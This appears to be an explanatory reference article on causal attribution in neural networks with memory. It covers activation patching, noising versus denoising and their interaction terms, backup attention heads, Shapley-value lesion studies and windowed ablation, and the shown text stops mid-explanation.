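# Causal attribution of components in recurrent and agentic AI systems whose internal states carry history

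## What does it mean to credit a component in a system with memory?

In neural network research, causal attribution means explaining a network's behaviour by finding the parts that made a difference to it. Researchers change one part of a trained network, let the rest compute as usual, and compare the behaviour with and without the change. The part may be a neuron, a layer, or an attention head. Attention heads move information between words in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls any part studied this way a component, and the word extends easily to one step in an AI agent's run.

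Researchers have to choose what counts as a component, because networks do not divide neatly into parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that individual neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span several layers. Anyone making a causal claim about a component therefore has to specify what kind of component they mean.

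In a system with memory, the credit a component receives depends on when someone changes the system, how long the change lasts, and when they measure the result. Many systems carry information from earlier computation to later computation, such as a running summary of the text so far or a file of notes. Changing such a system partway through changes a state that earlier computation has shaped. The change may then persist or fade, or later computation may undo it.

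### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that give each variable's value from the values of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on the grill

If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation unchanged. Setting the flame to 1 makes the meat rare but leaves the knob at 3, because intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes.

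A neural network already fits this description. Each activation (the number that a unit puts out on a given input) is a variable, and the network's weights supply its equation. In *Causal Abstraction*, a paper on when a simple causal model agrees with a detailed one, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, which nobody can do for the weather, a brain or an economy. They also separate hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from soft ones, which give it a new equation. Attribution is hard mainly because researchers must choose which change to make and work out what they can conclude from the result. Access is rarely the obstacle, at least for people who hold the weights.

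### Activation patching

The standard experiment of this kind is activation patching. It replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run, so the new value is one that the network really produces on some input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with a question about landmarks, which goes roughly like this:

1. Pick two prompts that differ in one fact. "The Colosseum is in" should lead to "Rome", and "The Louvre is in" should lead to "Paris". Call the run on the first prompt the clean run and the run on the second the corrupted run.
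2. Run the network on both prompts and save the activations.
3. Choose a site, for instance the output of one layer at one word.
4. Run one of the prompts again. When the computation reaches the chosen site, overwrite the activation there with the saved one from the other run, and let everything downstream compute as usual.
5. Measure how the output moved, then repeat for other sites.

For the measurement, Heimersheim and Nanda put most trust in the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the network assigns to a candidate next word before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the difference here is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Researchers usually rescale the result. Writing $m$ for the output measure, and with clean activations going into the corrupted run,

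$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch. The effect is 6/8, or 0.75, which is usually read as the patch restoring three quarters of the behaviour. But a patch that destroyed the network's ability to tell the two cities apart would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.5 without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive and advise checking the logits of the individual answers too. Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats as a sign that the site interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different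 measures, and different ways of corrupting the prompt, could lead to different interpretations.

The direction of the patch also matters. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to test which ones are enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to test which ones the behaviour needs. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results, using two imaginary circuits in which parts A and B feed an output C. If C needs both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it, because the other is still corrupted. If either one is enough for C, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one has no visible effect. A researcher who patched in only one direction could wrongly conclude that neither A nor B plays a role in one of the two circuits.

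### Where systems keep their history

The oldest of the relevant designs is the recurrent neural network, or RNN. It reads its input one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that step, and $f$ is the same function at every step. The network can retain information about earlier inputs only through $h$. Some variants carry more than one state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the long short-term memory network as having both a hidden state and a separate context state. An experimenter who restores only the hidden state therefore leaves the history in the context state unchanged.

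*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports an experiment that shows how much a hidden state can hold in recurrent networks that choose actions. Starting with no history, the networks typically took about 250 steps to converge on good behaviour. They typically took about 50 when they started an episode with a hidden state copied from after convergence. Most of the copied state was unnecessary for this speedup. The networks still took about 50 steps when the experimenters kept only the directions that a statistical analysis had ranked highest and randomised the others. When the experimenters randomised those top directions and kept the rest, the networks again took the full 250.

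State-space models, of which the language model Mamba is the best known, also update a state at every step. The update is linear in the state, meaning that the model multiplies the old state by some numbers and then adds a contribution from the new input. Patching works on these models too. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) scored several candidate circuits in Mamba, and the strongest kind got 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. The lower sufficiency score suggests that the behaviour draws on several circuits at once.

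In a looped transformer the steps are passes through the network instead of items of input. The model sends its internal state through the same stack of layers again and again, and each pass updates every position in the text at once. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, write the general form as

$$h^{(t+1)} = B\big(\Phi(h^{(t)}, e)\big)$$

where $B$ is the shared stack, $e$ stands for the encoded input, and $\Phi$ says how the input enters each pass. One of the two designs they study adds the input again at every pass. The other supplies it only at the start, so that later passes know about the input only what the state has preserved. A damaged state is presumably easier to repair in the first design, since the original question keeps arriving.

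An ordinary transformer has no recurrent state, but it does have a memory. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each attention head computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the system stores in the attention cache. When a later token arrives, the head compares it with the stored keys and takes a weighted sum of the stored values. An RNN overwrites its state at every step, whereas the cache only grows and its old entries normally stay the same. An altered entry therefore remains available to every later token, though later heads may not use it. Changing an activation at the tenth token does not affect the entries for the first nine.

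An agent's history is stored in even more places. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, the code that builds each prompt, calls tools and manages state. Unless someone retrains it, the model retains nothing between calls. History carries over through the context window (the text that the model receives on a given call, often a shortened record of earlier steps), any memory files or databases that the harness keeps, and the environment. A file that the agent deleted at step 3 is still missing at step 40. A change to the model's activations during step 3 has no effect after that call unless it altered what the model wrote or did, or the harness reuses the cache from that call. In their review of research on the cognition of such agents, van Duijn and colleagues find that evidence about internal mechanisms is mostly absent.

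### One component, many variables

Drawn as a graph, the recurrence $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ has an arrow from the state back to itself. The usual remedy is unrolling, which gives every step its own copy of each variable. Over three steps:

$$h_1 = f(h_0, x_1)$$
$$h_2 = f(h_1, x_2)$$
$$h_3 = f(h_2, x_3) = f(f(f(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)$$

Unrolling removes the loop and leaves an ordinary causal model, like the grill, but with more variables. Suppose somebody wants to know what unit 5 of the hidden state does. The program has a single unit 5, but the unrolled model has a separate variable for it after each of the three steps. If the network reads a thousand tokens, there are a thousand such variables.

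*Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) distinguishes two graphs of time series data. The full time graph contains every variable at every step, while the summary graph has one node per series. The claim "unit 5 matters" describes the summary graph, but interventions happen in the full time graph, so the experimenter must specify the steps at which unit 5 is changed.

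*Towards a Scientific Method for Dynamical Systems* (2020) treats this as a fundamental flaw. In its example of a population living off a resource, switching off one process means cutting an arrow at every time step, without end, and it concludes that standard causal models are unfit for such systems. That conclusion seems too strong for neural networks, because their runs are finite and cutting a thousand arrows is tedious but well defined. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2016) offers a more useful idea, in which an intervention over time forces a variable to follow a whole trajectory of values instead of a single one.

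The copies of a component can also do quite different jobs. Liang and colleagues trained a looped transformer to follow chains of relations between entities, with the relations listed in the prompt. At each pass the model selects one relation and applies it. Two passes after the model had used a relation, the experimenters saved the internal state at that relation's position. They then inserted the saved state at the pass when the relation was due, keeping the token, the position and the place in the network the same. For the fourteenth relation on inputs of length 20, the rate of correct steps fell from 93.8% to 9.4%. An attribution to "the state at position 14" that didn't specify the pass would have mixed a state the model could use with one it could not.

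An attribution has to include both the step and the duration of the intervention. A pulse intervention acts at one step, a windowed intervention acts over a chosen stretch of steps, and a sustained intervention acts at every step from its start to the end of the run.

### A leaky unit

The smallest useful example is a single unit that keeps nine tenths of its old value and adds the new input:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

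Adding 1 to the input at step $t$ changes the state at step 10 by $0.9^{10-t}$, since the extra amount shrinks by a tenth at each later step. Because the unit is linear, the effects of several additions sum.

| Intervention | Change in $h_{10}$ |
|---|---|
| Pulse: add 1 at step 1 | 0.39 |
| Pulse: add 1 at step 10 | 1.00 |
| Windowed: add 1 at each of steps 4 to 6 | 1.78 |
| Sustained: add 1 at each of steps 1 to 10 | 6.51 |
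| Sustained: hold the state 1 above its original value at each of steps 1 to 10 | 1.00 |

All five numbers are correct, but none of them is the importance of the unit. The first measures how much of an early disturbance survives to step 10. The fourth measures how far the state would drift if every input were larger by 1. The last row is included because "sustained" is ambiguous. Repeatedly adding to the input lets the additions accumulate, while holding the state at a fixed distance from its original course does not.

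The choice of intervention can also change how components rank. A second unit, $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 3x_t$, forgets faster than the first but responds more strongly. A pulse at step 1 changes its final state by 0.006, so the first unit looks about 66 times as influential. A pulse at step 10 changes it by 3, so the second unit looks three times as influential. A sustained addition changes the first unit's final state by 6.51 and the second's by 5.99, so the two look nearly equal. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons could mislead readers about which unit matters more, even if every detail were accurate.

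The measured effect of a change depends as much on when it is measured as on when the change is made. By step 50, the pulse from step 1 has shrunk from 0.39 to under 0.006. Steele, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects*, use a model of tumour growth to argue that in such systems the effect of an intervention is a function of time. In one of their examples, a treatment instantly cuts a tumour's volume by 60%. The treated and untreated tumours eventually reach the same final size, so a trial that measured late enough would find no effect.

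Their remedy is to separate interventions on a system's state from interventions on its dynamics, the equations that determine how the state changes. With a constant input of 1, the leaky unit settles at 10, and a pulse moves it off that value only temporarily. Changing the factor from 0.9 to 0.95 makes it settle at 20 instead. In a network, patching an activation intervenes on the state, while editing a weight intervenes on the dynamics. Even if patching a component's activation has no lasting effect, the behaviour may still depend on that component's weights throughout.

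### Three questions under one word

Even when the step and the duration are fixed, people use "attribution" for answers to different questions. For example, the first leaky unit could start at zero and have an alarm that sounds if $h_{10}$ is above 1. Inputs of 1 arrive at steps 1 and 9, with nothing in between. The state at step 10 is 0.39 + 0.90 = 1.29, so the alarm sounds.

One way to assign credit is to ask what would have changed the outcome. Removing either input would have kept the alarm silent, since the state ends at 0.90 without the first and at 0.39 without the second. For an agent, the corresponding experiment might be to resample one step from the unchanged model and let the run continue from there.

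Someone else may ask what carried the information from the first input to the alarm, and patching suits this question. If we take a run without the first input and copy in the state at step 5 from the original run, the alarm sounds. Copying in the state at any other step from 1 to 10 works just as well. All ten states therefore get a perfect score for carrying the same information, though none of them is its source. The general reason, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, is that an activation patched from a clean run was computed from clean versions of everything before it.

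Results on real models should be read the same way. *Refit the Probe* (2026) patched a small Mamba model on two tasks, judging whether a count is odd or even and matching brackets. Replacing the output of a single late layer, at the position where the answer is read off, recovered 97.5% and 98.4% of the gap between corrupted and clean runs, although the rest of the corrupted history stayed in place. This is good evidence that the late state holds nearly all the information needed for the answer, but weak evidence about where the model did the counting, since only one block of computation came after the patch.

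A state can also hold information that isn't used, so *Where's the Plan?* (2026) not only decoded a planned rhyme from language models' activations but also patched those activations. In Gemma-3-27B, the position where a patch could redirect the rhyme moved from the last word of the line to the line break at around layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it stayed at the last word.

The remaining question is how to divide the credit. Removing either input prevents the alarm, so crediting each input with the full effect of its removal adds up to 200% of the alarm. The surplus is an interaction effect, a part of the outcome that exists only because both inputs were present. Giving each input half the credit relies on a judgment about fairness, since no run of the system measured a half. The shares also depend on which components are counted as contributors. The state at step 5 was 0.66, and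 all of it came from the input at step 1, so counting that state as a third contributor would credit the first input twice.

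## How much of an effect belongs to one component when components interact?

Removing either input silenced the leaky unit's alarm, so the two removal effects added up to twice the total effect. Patching experiments inside networks produce the same excess. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) accounts for it by treating patching as a form of causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

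### What noising and denoising measure

Let $a$ be the clean input, $a'$ the corrupted input and $M$ the component under test, say an attention head. $Y(a, M(a'))$ is then the output on the clean input when the head has the activation it would have had on the corrupted one. A full experiment has four runs:

| | Component clean | Component corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else clean | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ |
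| Everything else corrupted | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a')$ |

The total effect of switching inputs is $Y(a) - Y(a')$. Noising compares the two runs in the top row, which gives the natural indirect effect (NIE). Denoising compares the two in the bottom row, which gives the pure indirect effect (PIE):

$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$
$$\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The names can confuse, because Judea Pearl's original 2001 definition used "natural indirect effect" for the second quantity. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the interaction term:

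$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

So NIE = PIE + INT, where INT is the component's effect when the rest of the network is clean minus its effect when the rest is corrupted. Noising includes this interaction and denoising leaves it out.

This term can be large in transformers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, so information from earlier layers can always travel around the patched component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this information the component's bypass. Later layers combine the component's contribution with the bypass nonlinearly, and INT is the part of the result that neither produces alone.

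The total effect is the sum of the component's pure effect, the bypass's pure effect and INT. The component and the bypass share INT, which stays the same if they trade places in the formula. Noising includes all of INT in the tested component's effect, while denoising excludes it. Calling the denoising result "pure" therefore doesn't make it the correct measurement.

### A gate and a stored state

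Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove their results for transformers. The extension to carried state is this reference's own derivation, but it is simple. INT is defined using only the four outputs, which an experimenter can produce in any recurrent network by setting one component and giving the rest a clean or a corrupted history. The bypass then also includes the state left by earlier steps.

Take a network that stores a number $s$ at an early step. At a later step it computes a gate $m$ from the current input and outputs $Y = ms$, so the gate decides whether the memory gets out. Both $m$ and $s$ are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The four outputs are:

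- gate clean, state clean: 1 × 1 = 1
- gate corrupted, state clean: 0 × 1 = 0
- gate clean, state corrupted: 1 × 0 = 0
- gate corrupted, state corrupted: 0 × 0 = 0

The gate scores 1 − 0 = 1 under noising and 0 − 0 = 0 under denoising. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is the total effect. The state gets the same two scores, so the two components' scores sum to 2 under noising and 0 under denoising, while the total effect is 1.

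With other values, noising gives the gate a score of $(m - m')s$ and denoising gives it $(m - m')s'$, where primes mark corrupted values, so both scores depend on the state. If the stored number loses a tenth of its value at every step and the gate opens nine steps after storage, $s$ has fallen to 0.39 of its original value. The gate's noising score has shrunk by the same factor, although the gate works exactly as before. Differences between the scores of gates at different steps therefore partly reflect how long the numbers they act on have been stored.

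In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, the gate and the state form an AND circuit. In an OR circuit, where either part is enough, noising gives each part an effect of 0 and denoising gives each part an effect of 1, so the INT is −1. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in general, noising misses parts of OR circuits and denoising misses parts of AND circuits. Both methods fully recover a third kind of circuit, the ADDER, whose parts contribute independently. Denoising alone can therefore easily miss a memory that the network reads through a gate.

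The interaction also depends on the output measure. In the alarm example, the two inputs contribute 0.39 and 0.90 to the final state, and these contributions add, so INT is 0 if the researcher measures the state. The alarm goes off only when the state exceeds 1, which requires both inputs, so INT is 1 if the researcher measures the alarm.

### When the interaction is small

Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's activation between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ the change in its bypass, and $\Psi$ the function that turns their sum into the output. If $\Psi$ is smooth, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

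$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

The last factor is the largest curvature of $\Psi$ in the region between the four runs, which measures how sharply the output bends there. The interaction must be small if either the component or the bypass barely changes, or if the later computation is nearly linear. In the gate example, the interaction equals the bound because both changes are 1 and the product $ms$ has a curvature of 1.

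For a recurrent network, the bound suggests that interactions will often grow with the length of the corrupted history, because the carried state can drift further from its clean trajectory at each step. A network that forgets quickly would be an exception.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues then scored every attention head in several models by both noising and denoising, and compared the rankings. One task was indirect-object identification, in which the model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should answer "Mary". In another, the greater-than task, the prompt gives the year an event began and the model has to fill in a later year. A rank correlation of 1 means noising and denoising put the heads in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

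| Task | Change in the corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word, between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | starting year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | all names new, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | all names new, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
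| Greater-than | starting year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

A test of gender bias fell in between, at 0.603. The two indirect-object results for GPT-2 small are the most informative because they differ only in the corrupted prompt, and changing it lowered the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509. At a correlation of 0.10, a researcher who switched from noising to denoising would get an almost unrelated list of important heads.

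A method can do well on some benchmarks without having to handle interactions. Developers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from short programs by a tool called Tracr, because the right answer is then known. Tracr keeps each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so contributions seldom mix. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs.

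### Several components and their backups

Researchers usually go on to remove whole sets of components. Write $Y(\mathcal{C})$ for the output of a clean run in which every component in the set $\mathcal{C}$ has its corrupted activation, and $Y(\emptyset)$ for the output of the clean run itself. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(\mathcal{C}) = \sum_{i} \text{NIE}_i + \sum_{G} \text{xINT}_G$$

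Here $i$ runs over the single components in $\mathcal{C}$, and $G$ over every pair, triple and larger group of them. The cross-interaction, xINT, is what a group adds beyond its smaller parts. Each NIE still contains its own INT. For two components, xINT is the loss from removing both minus the two separate losses. Noising the gate costs 1, noising the state costs 1, and noising both still costs only 1, which makes xINT −1. (INT was +1 for the same pair. The signs differ because the formulas do, and both express the fact that each part is useless without the other.)

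Cross-interactions can be positive too. In the greater-than task, removing one of GPT-2 small's early feed-forward layers lowered the output measure by 0.374, and removing another lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, because each had partly compensated for the other's removal. Measuring every such term soon becomes impossible as the number of components grows, since a set of 26 components has about 67 million terms.

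The best-known circuit in a language model is the one Kevin Wang and colleagues mapped for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. It contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Three of the 26, the name movers, write the correct name to the output. Eight others are backup heads, which Wang and colleagues found by removing the name movers and looking for heads that then took effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this compensation in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest.

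Heimersheim and Nanda expected name movers to stay visible in noising experiments despite the backups, since earlier work had found that backups replace only about 70% of what the network loses. That expectation was too optimistic for this circuit. Denoising gives the strongest name mover, head 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9), a score of 2.575. Its interaction of −2.281 reduces its noising score to 0.294, and it drops from first to twelfth. Head 9.6, another name mover, drops from second to 142nd of 144.

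Denoising can also miss a component's effect. Head 5.5 helps detect that a name occurs twice. It ranks second by noising, with a score of 1.082, but its denoising score is 0.020. The corrupted prompt repeats no name, so the head has nothing to detect when it alone is restored.

The evidence suggests that a negative INT does not reliably identify backup heads. Four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers and have negative INT, yet the effects of three of these four hardly changed when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers. The largest change came from head 11.2, whose INT is close to zero. It went from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24, which is more than half of the total change of about 1.06 across all eight heads. That total is close to the rise of 1.11 that Gong and colleagues measured, but the comparison is loose because the methods differ.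 Gong and colleagues set heads to zero and counted direct contributions, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted activations from corrupted prompts and measured total effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activations and gradient as an irrelevant head, and the same zero effect when removed from the intact model. This limits every method that scores components one at a time. Their effects differ only once the primary component is gone, so the method Gong and colleagues propose measures each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.941 at identifying the documented backups, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar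 damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to the amount of disruption.

It has two weaknesses. The analyst must already know which primary components to remove, and the growth scores correlated only weakly with direct measurements of repair across 12 further tests (average rank correlation 0.12).

Removing all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but removing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75. The smaller removal did more harm on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, so the result is not an artifact of averaging. It arises because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on the circuit. Removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already gone, because they then push the model towards the wrong name. No single number for the contribution of those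 118 heads can capture both effects.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

If a single number is what someone wants, game theory offers a principled one. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the 1950s for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Imagine adding the components to an empty network one by one, in some order, and noting how much each improves performance when it arrives. A component's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders:

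$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \big[ v(P_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i(R)) \big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the performance with only the components in $S$ working, $R$ runs over all $n!$ orders of the components, and $P_i(R)$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in $R$. The players can be anything an experimenter can switch on and off, including the steps of an agent's run.

The gate and the state can be added in two orders. If the gate is added first, it contributes 0, because there is no memory to let out. This is its denoising score. If it is added second, it contributes 1, which is its noising score. The gate's Shapley value is the average of the two, one half, and the state's is also one half. When the only two players are a component and the rest of the network, the component's Shapley value is always the midpoint between its denoising and noising scores, or PIE + INT/2.

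Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list the four rules, or axioms, behind the value:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the performance of the whole system (counted from zero for the empty one).
- Symmetry: components that add the same amount to every combination get equal shares.
- Dummy: a component that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if the performance measure is the sum of two others, each component's share is the sum of its shares under the two.

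No other way of dividing the total satisfies all four rules. Noising and denoising both break the efficiency rule in the gate example, since their scores add up to 2 and 0 respectively.

The formula can divide any quantity, whether or not an intervention produced it. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a shortened version to divide the entropy of attention heads' patterns, a measure of how varied those patterns are. This version gives each head its own score plus half of its interaction with every other head, and ignores larger groups. A head's share does not directly measure how the model's answers would change without that head, even when the share is high.

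### Lesions in a network that plays Space Invaders

Neuroscientists had reasons to worry about removing components one at a time long before researchers began patching transformers. In the Sprague effect, damage to one brain region disrupts a behaviour, and further damage to a second region restores it. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, looked for such effects in a network small enough to study completely. It had 19 neurons and 51 connections, and an evolutionary algorithm had shaped both its wiring and its weights to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people.

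They first disabled every neuron and every connection, one at a time, and had the network play 512 sets of 16 games after each lesion. They could not test every combination of lesions, so they sampled 1,000 random orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections. This produced around 70,000 different combinations, and they calculated Shapley values from the scores.

When components were lesioned one at a time, removing neuron 0 had almost no effect, but cutting its feedback connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. This was puzzling because removing the neuron also removes that loop. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value among the neurons, and its loop had the highest among the connections. The connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0, which had looked unimportant in the single lesions, had a large negative Shapley value.

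Recordings of the neurons' activity showed how the two connections interact. Neuron 0 stands for "do nothing". The input from neuron −4 excites it, and the feedback loop inhibits it. Cutting only the loop makes neuron 0 overactive, so the player mostly stands still. Cutting the input as well removes the excitation, and the network plays normally again.

A simplified case shows where the two scores come from. Suppose the network scores 0 when it has the input but not the loop, and 1 otherwise. Adding the loop first gains nothing, and adding it after the input gains 1, so the loop's Shapley value is the average, one half. The input's value is minus one half. But if the loop and the input count as one component, that component's value is zero, because the network scores 1 with both or with neither. By this reasoning, neuron 0 as a whole should not have ranked first among the neurons, as it did,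 so the mechanism explains the connection scores better than the neuron's score.

### Larger models

Dixit and colleagues applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 blocks called "experts". Each of its 32 layers has eight experts, and the model uses two of them for each token. They sampled 1,000 of the possible orders and measured performance on arithmetic, language identification and capital cities. The analysis took almost nine days on one high-end graphics processor, even after they had compressed the model to speed it up.

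Removing one expert in the first layer caused a 16% drop from an average accuracy of 87.8%, while removing the other seven in that layer made no significant difference. The ranking also carried over to a set of school mathematics problems that had not been used in the scoring, of which the intact model solved about 65%. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy on these problems by 14%. Removing a single top contributor lowered it by about as much, and without the top 40 the model solved none of them. This is decent evidence that the values separate important experts from unimportant ones, although a ranking from single removals might have passed the same test.

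Each lesion lasted for the whole run in both the game-playing network and Mixtral. The scores therefore measure the effects of sustained interventions and do not show when a component matters. Researchers would need to measure contributions over time to determine that. Sampling 1,000 orders also leaves some error in every score.

### Does a fair share describe a mechanism?

Dixit and colleagues concede that their values show what each unit contributes and not how it does so. The concession matters more than it may seem, because circuits that work quite differently can produce identical shares:

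| When the output is 1 | Noising score of A | Denoising score of A | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if A and B are both present (gate and state) | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| If at least one of A and B is present (backup) | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| A and B each add ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Removing A breaks the first circuit, has no effect on the second and halves the output of the third. A's Shapley value is one half in all three, so an engineer can't use it to predict what will happen when A fails. An engineer can distinguish the circuits by using the noising and denoising scores together, though each score is misleading alone.

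A component can affect the output and still have a Shapley value of zero. Suppose the output is 1 when exactly one of A and B is present. Adding A raises the output by 1 if A comes before B and lowers it by 1 if A comes after, so A's average contribution is zero. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that relevant input features can get zero credit in this way, and that irrelevant ones can get some. The example shows that the first result also applies to lesions. The second does not, because the dummy rule gives zero credit to any component whose removal never changes the output.

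Other criticism of Shapley values applies less well to lesion studies. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) finds no general relationship between a variable's Shapley value and causation. It studies variables that help to predict an outcome, and a good predictor need not be a cause. In a lesion study, every $v(S)$ comes from an intervention, so the shares are at least shares of a causal effect.

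Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that fixing the mathematical problems with Shapley values introduces further complexity, such as a need for causal reasoning. Heskes, Claassen and Sijben (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, accept that need and use a version in which setting one variable also changes whatever depends on it. If the gate now copies the stored state instead of reading the current input, restoring the state alone opens the gate and yields 1, while restoring the gate alone still yields 0. The state's share therefore rises to 1 and the gate's falls to 0. The ordinary calculation would still give one half each, because it holds the gate shut until the gate itself is restored. A Shapley value can therefore reflect some of the mechanism if the analyst already knows which component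 drives which.

Despite the objection, the method still works for deciding where to look. Fakhar and Hilgetag used the values to pick out two of 51 connections, then used recordings to find out what those two did.

Some researchers prefer to report more than one number for each component. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove that adding a score for each pair of components isn't always enough. Their example has three inputs and an output that depends on whether an odd number of them are on. Some standard pair scores are zero in this case, and others are a misleading plus or minus one quarter. They propose recording how much a component adds in its worst context, on its own, and in its best context. The worst-case figure is its unique contribution, the increase from worst case to solo is redundancy, and the increase from solo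 to best case is synergy. A gate that adds nothing on its own but 1 in its best context has a synergy of 1 and nothing else, a backup has a redundancy of 1, and a component that adds one half in every context has a unique contribution of one half.

Aghilar and colleagues applied this to ten heads of the indirect-object circuit, running all 1,024 combinations. The strongest synergy, 0.383, was between an induction head, which helps to detect the repeated name, and the heads that suppress that name. This fits Vaidyanathan and colleagues' finding that the suppressing heads and the heads that detect the repetition all lose effect without one another. The name movers do similar work, so redundancy should dominate among them, but their average synergy (0.272) exceeded their average redundancy (0.165). Each pair's figures come from the most extreme of 256 contexts, so one unusual combination of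 missing heads can determine them.

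## Where is the memory held, and when does each component act on it?

A single score for a whole run, like those from the lesions in the game-playing network and in Mixtral, can hide a component that matters only briefly. Suppose a network must remember a bit that arrives at step 3 and report it at step 100. A write gate copies the bit into a memory unit at step 3, and the unit holds it until the end. Disabling either one for the whole run ruins the answer, so sustained lesions cannot distinguish them. If an experimenter instead disables each for one step at a time and averages the damage over the 100 steps, the memory unit scores 0.98 and the gate only 0.01, even though the network needs both equally. Plotting the damage at each step shows how they differ, with a single spike at step 3 for the gate and a plateau from step 3 onwards for the memory unit.

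### Ablating a window and tracing the connections

Windowed ablation measures this profile. The experimenter holds a unit at zero (or another baseline) over a chosen stretch of steps, records the damage, and then repeats the test with the window moved along. A wide window makes it harder to tell when the unit matters, but a narrow one can miss a unit that could act at any of several steps. For example, if the gate could also copy the bit at steps 4 and 5, disabling it at step 3 alone would do no harm.

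Ablation gives the size of a unit's effect but not the route it took through the other units. To find the route, researchers linearize the state update, which means approximating it by a straight-line rule for small changes:

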